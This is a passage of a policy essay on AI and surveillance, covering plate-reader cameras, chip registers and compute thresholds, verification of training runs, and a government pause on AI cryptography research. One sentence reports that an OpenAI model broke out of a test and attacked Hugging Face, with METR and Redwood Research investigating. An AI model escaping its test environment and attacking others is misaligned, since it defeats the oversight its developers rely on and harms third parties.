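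Flock replied that its system had worked correctly. It had found the characters the police asked for, and the company said it would have reported a match even if the 10 had been full size. Police want alerts for partial plates because sometimes a partial plate is all they have, and Flock says it trains officers to check the whole plate before they act. Matching partial plates is a reasonable way to avoid missing a stolen car, but it also produces more false alarms, which Flock has chosen to accept and relies on police officers to catch. Schneier and Cohn noted that Flock has counted database hits as solved crimes, which would make a system with many false alarms look more successful.

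Schneier also cited records, obtained by the news site 404 Media, showing that police had used the cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars. One search was for a "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. In one Illinois town, The Intercept found more than 1,200 Flock searches in loitering cases. The searches may all have been legal, but a town that agreed to cameras to find stolen cars did not necessarily agree to their use in loitering cases.

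### Searches that reveal less

Leong wanted surveillance that ignores everything except the gravest threats, and some techniques for that already exist. In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel compared two ways to find a bomb in a bag. A police officer who opens the bag sees everything in it, while a perfectly accurate sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also tell whether the dog barked. Garfinkel thought software could work like the dog, by examining data and showing people only what matters.

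His best example concerned a thief who robs three banks. To find out who was near all three, the police would traditionally collect the records of every phone that used the nearby cell towers, which could mean tens of thousands of people, and look for numbers on all three lists. With secure multiparty computation, the computers that hold the lists can work out the overlap together without revealing anything else, so the police receive perhaps one or two names. Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used a related technique to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

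Garfinkel also argued that automation could make watchers more accountable. Some NSA employees used to look up their partners and exes, often enough that the agency had a slang term for it, LOVEINT. Software has no personal motive to do this, and it can keep a reliable log of every search. He pointed out that auditors can measure how often a face recognition system is wrong, but can hardly do the same for an officer's hunches. He thought AI was less of a black box than a human brain. Geer had argued in 2015 that the more efficient an algorithm becomes, the harder it is to find out what it is doing. An agency could act on both points by logging every search and choosing software it can inspect, even if that software is less efficient.

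These methods limit what a search reveals but not what the police may search for. The calculation that finds everyone who was near three banks can also find everyone who attended three protests. Garfinkel's partial answer was another technique, zero-knowledge proofs, which can show the public that an agency is still following an approved procedure without disclosing the details. But somebody still has to approve the procedure, and a legislature that approves searches for bank robbers could later extend them to loiterers.

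Wider searches are also easier to defend if they do little harm to privacy. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an online essay, gives two reasons why American police need permission to look at people's records. Officers might look for personal reasons, and searching the phone records of all of Los Angeles after every murder there is rarely informative. Both reasons weaken if software reads the records and shows officers only the likely suspects. A court that relied on these reasons alone might eventually allow the police to search everyone's records after every murder.

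Nielsen has called for "provably beneficial surveillance", but in an interview with Sina (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, he did not explain how anyone would prove the benefit. Companies such as Google arguably watch people more closely than the East German secret police did, yet he thought they had abused that power surprisingly little. He doubted that competition was the main reason, since avoiding Google has drawbacks. He speculated that companies are restrained by their need for employees to build and run their systems, because employees refuse to do things they find horrible enough. If he is right, AI weakens this safeguard by replacing the employees who might refuse.

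### Companies that refuse, and companies that watch

AI suppliers can refuse too, as Anthropic did. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* described law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by the company's restrictions on using Claude for surveillance. By early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reported that the dispute was partly about how far the military could use Claude to conduct surveillance and compile information about US citizens and residents. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not agree, and the company lost its contract. The Pentagon also called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according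 to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Anthropic's lawyers were soon fighting the designation, and OpenAI replaced the company as the military's main AI supplier.

The Pentagon had a fair point that elected officials, not a company, should decide what the government may do. But American law allows a great deal of surveillance, because agencies can buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagined federal agents using such data to unmask people who post about protests. Someone could be identified just because they had once linked an anonymous account to a shop for a discount. A promise to obey the law would not rule this out, and neither would one company's refusal if the government can find another supplier.

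Anthropic later faced accusations that it was watching people itself. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He relied on job advertisements and a podcast interview with Anthropic's security managers. One manager described how Samdesk, a risk-detection company, gave an hour's warning that a protest had been moved earlier, which let staff take an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. An advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the "global threats" to track, along with terrorism and crime. Boguslaw called the approach "pre-crime" because the company aimed to predict incidents and sometimes reported people to the police before anything had happened. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. A few days later, Ulaş (2026)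 wrote in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, an article on a Turkish website, that the company rejected the claims.

The incidents Boguslaw described differ in seriousness. Any company might check when a protest will block the street outside a hotel. Listing activism with terrorism is more worrying, because analysts may start to treat lawful opponents as suspects. In the hardest case, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but would not show them the messages, citing its own policy. The man told a reporter that he was joking. Few people would want a company to ignore such a message. But the police could not judge the threat without reading it, and the man could not easily answer the accusation when nobody would produce the evidence.

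To catch governments that misuse Claude, Anthropic also has to examine how people use it. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying, responded to the company's threat report by urging AI companies to detect and refuse requests that help governments pursue dissidents abroad. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they also wanted companies to disclose such cases, notify people and preserve the evidence. These measures are meant to protect people from surveillance, and they give AI companies good reasons to monitor and record what their customers do.

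## Monitoring chips and AI developers

A company that buys a network router can't easily tell whether somebody tampered with it between the factory and the loading dock. Geer (2010), in *Cybersecurity and National Policy*, counted this among the few computer problems serious enough to threaten a nation. He blamed global supply chains and the complexity of modern devices, and thought nobody could solve it without a surveillance state.

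AI chips have this kind of supply chain. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes, another firm builds into a server, and a reseller ships to a third country. Governments want to know where the chips end up and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Showing that nobody is means proving a negative, which Geer argues requires a complete record. But a large training run needs many chips, so a government can lose track of some and still rule out a large run.

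### Counting and locating chips

Compute monitoring means tracking who holds AI chips and what large computations they run. Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed treating AI chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

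Hendrycks and his coauthors would start with a register of high-end AI chips. Anyone selling one would apply for a license that identifies the chip, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centers to compare the chips there with the register. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors also use, would confirm that the chips had not moved. They expected undeclared data centers to be easy to find by satellite.

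A chip could also help prove its location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about a buyer in Singapore who gets chips legally and reroutes them to China. A server in Singapore would detect the move, because a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, could not reply within 10 milliseconds.

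None of this shows what a chip is computing. To learn that, inspectors would need data centers to report their large jobs, including the customer, the number of chips used and the duration. Inspectors would also need some way to check the reports.

The main American proposal on chip monitoring, the Chip Security Act, deals only with the location of chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be location pings, periodic on-site audits or another option. Rehman points out that the bill does not require audits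 to be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The bill also covers only exported chips, so it would not monitor what American companies train at home.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia, which belongs to the association, put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

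By early December 2026 the act was not yet law, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members also wanted in the defense bill.

### Who a compute threshold reaches

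A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during a real training run, or about 3.5×10²¹ in 100 days. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time therefore takes about 29,000 of these chips, while a run of 10²³ takes about 29, which fit in four standard servers.

The threshold also determines how complete the register has to be. Suppose the world has 10 million such chips (an invented number) and somebody has diverted just enough for one forbidden run. Inspectors pick chips from the register at random and check whether each is where it should be. The table shows how many chips they must check for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

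| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 100,000 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 1,000,000 |

A small agency could make 1,000 checks, but making a million would mean finding and examining one in ten of the world's AI chips, including those in universities and small firms. That would be much closer to the surveillance state Geer had in mind. The table somewhat understates the difficulty, because a missing chip may have broken, and a cheater could finish the largest run with about 7,900 chips by spreading it over a year.

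Geer's supply-chain claim is therefore true of some goods and not others. A single tampered router can let a spy into a network, so a buyer needs to know about every router. But one missing AI chip hardly matters, and nuclear inspectors likewise try to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, rather than every missing gram.

Existing laws set high thresholds for the computation used in training. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, applies above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Only well-funded organizations can afford training runs of that size. Geer wrote in 2010 that regulation is easiest when the regulated are few and already well regulated, and these AI developers meet at least the first condition.

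Their number may grow, because more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, with another invented number, that better methods cut the compute required to a third each year. After six years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.4×10²³, which 40 of the same chips can perform in 100 days. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and benchmark performance. That is a good reason to use compute to identify the most capable models in a given year, but a fixed compute threshold will correspond to a more capable model a few years later.

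A government that wants to retain control of a dangerous ability must therefore keep lowering the threshold, until it is inspecting universities. If it keeps the threshold fixed, it watches only the companies likely to reach each new ability first. In the example, that gives everyone else about six years to prepare before a small laboratory can reach the same ability. A fixed threshold restricts freedom much less, but it helps only if people use the time to build defenses. It would not be enough in the world Bostrom imagined, where defenses fail.

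### Who should control AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to prevent attacks on data centers. They expect powerful countries to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, and they think the threat of sabotage can deter such projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. Inspections would let a country show that a data center was only running ordinary consumer services, so that nobody attacked it by mistake. They call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on its own work. They also oppose a single national project to build superintelligence, and warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But a government that tracks chips to keep them from terrorists can also use its records to cut off a domestic opponent.

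Other advocates of central oversight want an international agreement to limit AI development directly. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, proposed in 2025 that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the size of training runs. Members would check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how their owners used them.

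Governments have been less specific. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could endorse all these principles without letting anyone count its chips. In 2010, Geer dismissed United Nations treaties as unenforceable and therefore popular with the worst offenders. He thought coalitions of willing countries were the best anyone could hope for.

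Critics of central oversight fear that governments will use real dangers to take control of AI and then keep it. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht predicted in August 2026 that security officials would clash with people who find such control illiberal. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are an early point of conflict. Officials ask whether users can remove these models' safeguards by training them further, and users can. Leicht expected officials to ask next whether paying customers could trick a closed model, or whether thieves could steal it from a data center. Companies can usually answer only that such attacks are unlikely or would take time, which does not satisfy an official whose job is to make failure impossible.

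Leicht argued that the government had already begun to control model releases without a law. It had stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, told OpenAI to delay a series of models, and used export controls to take another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, off the market. An executive order then told the NSA to define which models concern national security, and created a voluntary process for the government to see new models first. Leicht thought no sensible developer would again release a frontier model without asking the government. If he is right, frontier AI has moved from permitted by default to forbidden by default.

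He also thought this control could last. States failed to suppress some earlier technologies that were too hard to track, but the most advanced AI depends on large data centers and on chips that a government can monitor. The government could also use the best AI to watch everyone else's. This is a serious objection to compute monitoring, because a register accurate enough to enforce a treaty could also protect a monopoly. The objection is less convincing if monitoring thresholds are high enough to leave smaller developers alone and governments can resist lowering them.

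Leicht did not expect anyone to stop the government from taking more control, so he wanted to divide that control among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He worried most about secrecy, because once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. As an example of a better arrangement, he pointed to two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, that examined what went wrong after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

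Several laws already take a middle course. From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to a report in The Next Web that month.

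The state laws resemble a rule Geer suggested in 2010, that "no system may fail silently". They leave companies free to train and release models, but require them to describe the risks and report what goes wrong. The laws restrict freedom only a little, but they can't prove that nothing has gone wrong or that no one is developing AI in secret, because companies can report only the incidents they notice and auditors can visit only the developers they know about. Geer also warned that governments turn the few companies they can easily regulate into a private police force, as he thought they had done with telephone companies. He still preferred this to nationalizing the companies.

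### Checking the work without seeing it

An inspector who can see everything a data center computes can also steal it. Developers won't willingly show rivals their code or their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Rival governments have even more reason to keep each other's inspectors out.

Yonadav Shavit described one way around this in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* During training, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if the model changes but does not reveal its weights. The developer would keep a record of the whole run. Later, a computer that both sides trust would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the fingerprints matched. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would give about a 95 percent chance of catching at least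 one fake. The inspector would learn whether the run followed the rules without seeing the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using an AI as the inspector. It would read the code and commands inside the data center and report only whether the project complied. They called such inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible" and thought human inspectors were less suitable because humans might accidentally learn or leak secrets.

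Location checks are much closer to being ready for use than either of these methods, particularly if Foster's account of Nvidia's view is right. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras. Verifying what chips compute is harder, because the method has to work across thousands of chips whose owner may be trying to defeat it.

Geer's supply-chain problem also applies to these chips. Chinese officials would have to trust that a monitoring device in an American-designed chip did not secretly copy their work, while American officials would have to trust that the chip's Chinese owner had not altered the device. Each side could take apart a random sample of chips to look for tampering. This would probably reveal widespread alterations without requiring a surveillance state, but it would not prove that every chip was free of tampering.

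### The pause in code-breaking research

A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 raised the question of how far a government should restrict AI research for security. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards for resisting quantum computers did not share the flaws. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

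The statement did not mention a pause. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work in the field and whether to claim the right to see significant code-breaking results first. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause but said it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

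The request had a reasonable motive. The companies had told the government that they might be able to break encryption with enough compute, and VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A stolen discovery may help attackers before organizations replace their vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will probably take longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done.

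The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She agreed that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to act. But she wrote that people can trust a cryptographic system only after it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point about mathematics to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, though her argument does not depend on it.

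A pause takes some freedom from researchers. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on how a rival would learn of a weakness. Stopping the work helps if the rival would have to steal the finding, but mainly delays the defenders if the rival would discover it anyway. The joint statement is some evidence that rivals can discover weaknesses independently, since two companies found weaknesses separately. The timing also supports Goldwasser's position. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working on cryptography, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of that lead.

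The NSA's proposed first look is harder to trust because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so it could keep a weakness secret and use it. In this case it seems to have put defense first, since it issued a public warning sooner than even the companies expected. VandeHei praised the government's approach as "smart, proactive thinking", but he also compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions were wise, and Brin's proposal that the watched should watch the watchers can't work if the watched don't know they are being watched.

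A permanent ban would also be hard to enforce through chips. Someone can use a finished model to attack a cipher without starting a large training run, so a compute threshold may never apply. To catch that person, the company or the government has to examine what people ask the model to do. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards have to distinguish attackers from researchers who are testing a system to repair it, and will sometimes get this wrong.

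The clearance requirement would go further by making researchers get permission before doing certain kinds of mathematics. Geo News noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work. In 2010 Geer doubted that the government could grant clearances even to the managers of every critical American business. The government also tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed. It has more power over AI because the best models run in large data centers. But once a model has found a weakness, a person can write it down and take it out of the data center.

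Companies could instead continue the research in secure facilities, report weaknesses to the people who need to repair the vulnerable systems, and delay publishing until the repairs are done. This would keep most of the benefit of finding weaknesses early and restrict far fewer people. It would work only if the companies could protect their findings from theft, so the government would do better to test the companies' security than to stop their mathematical research.
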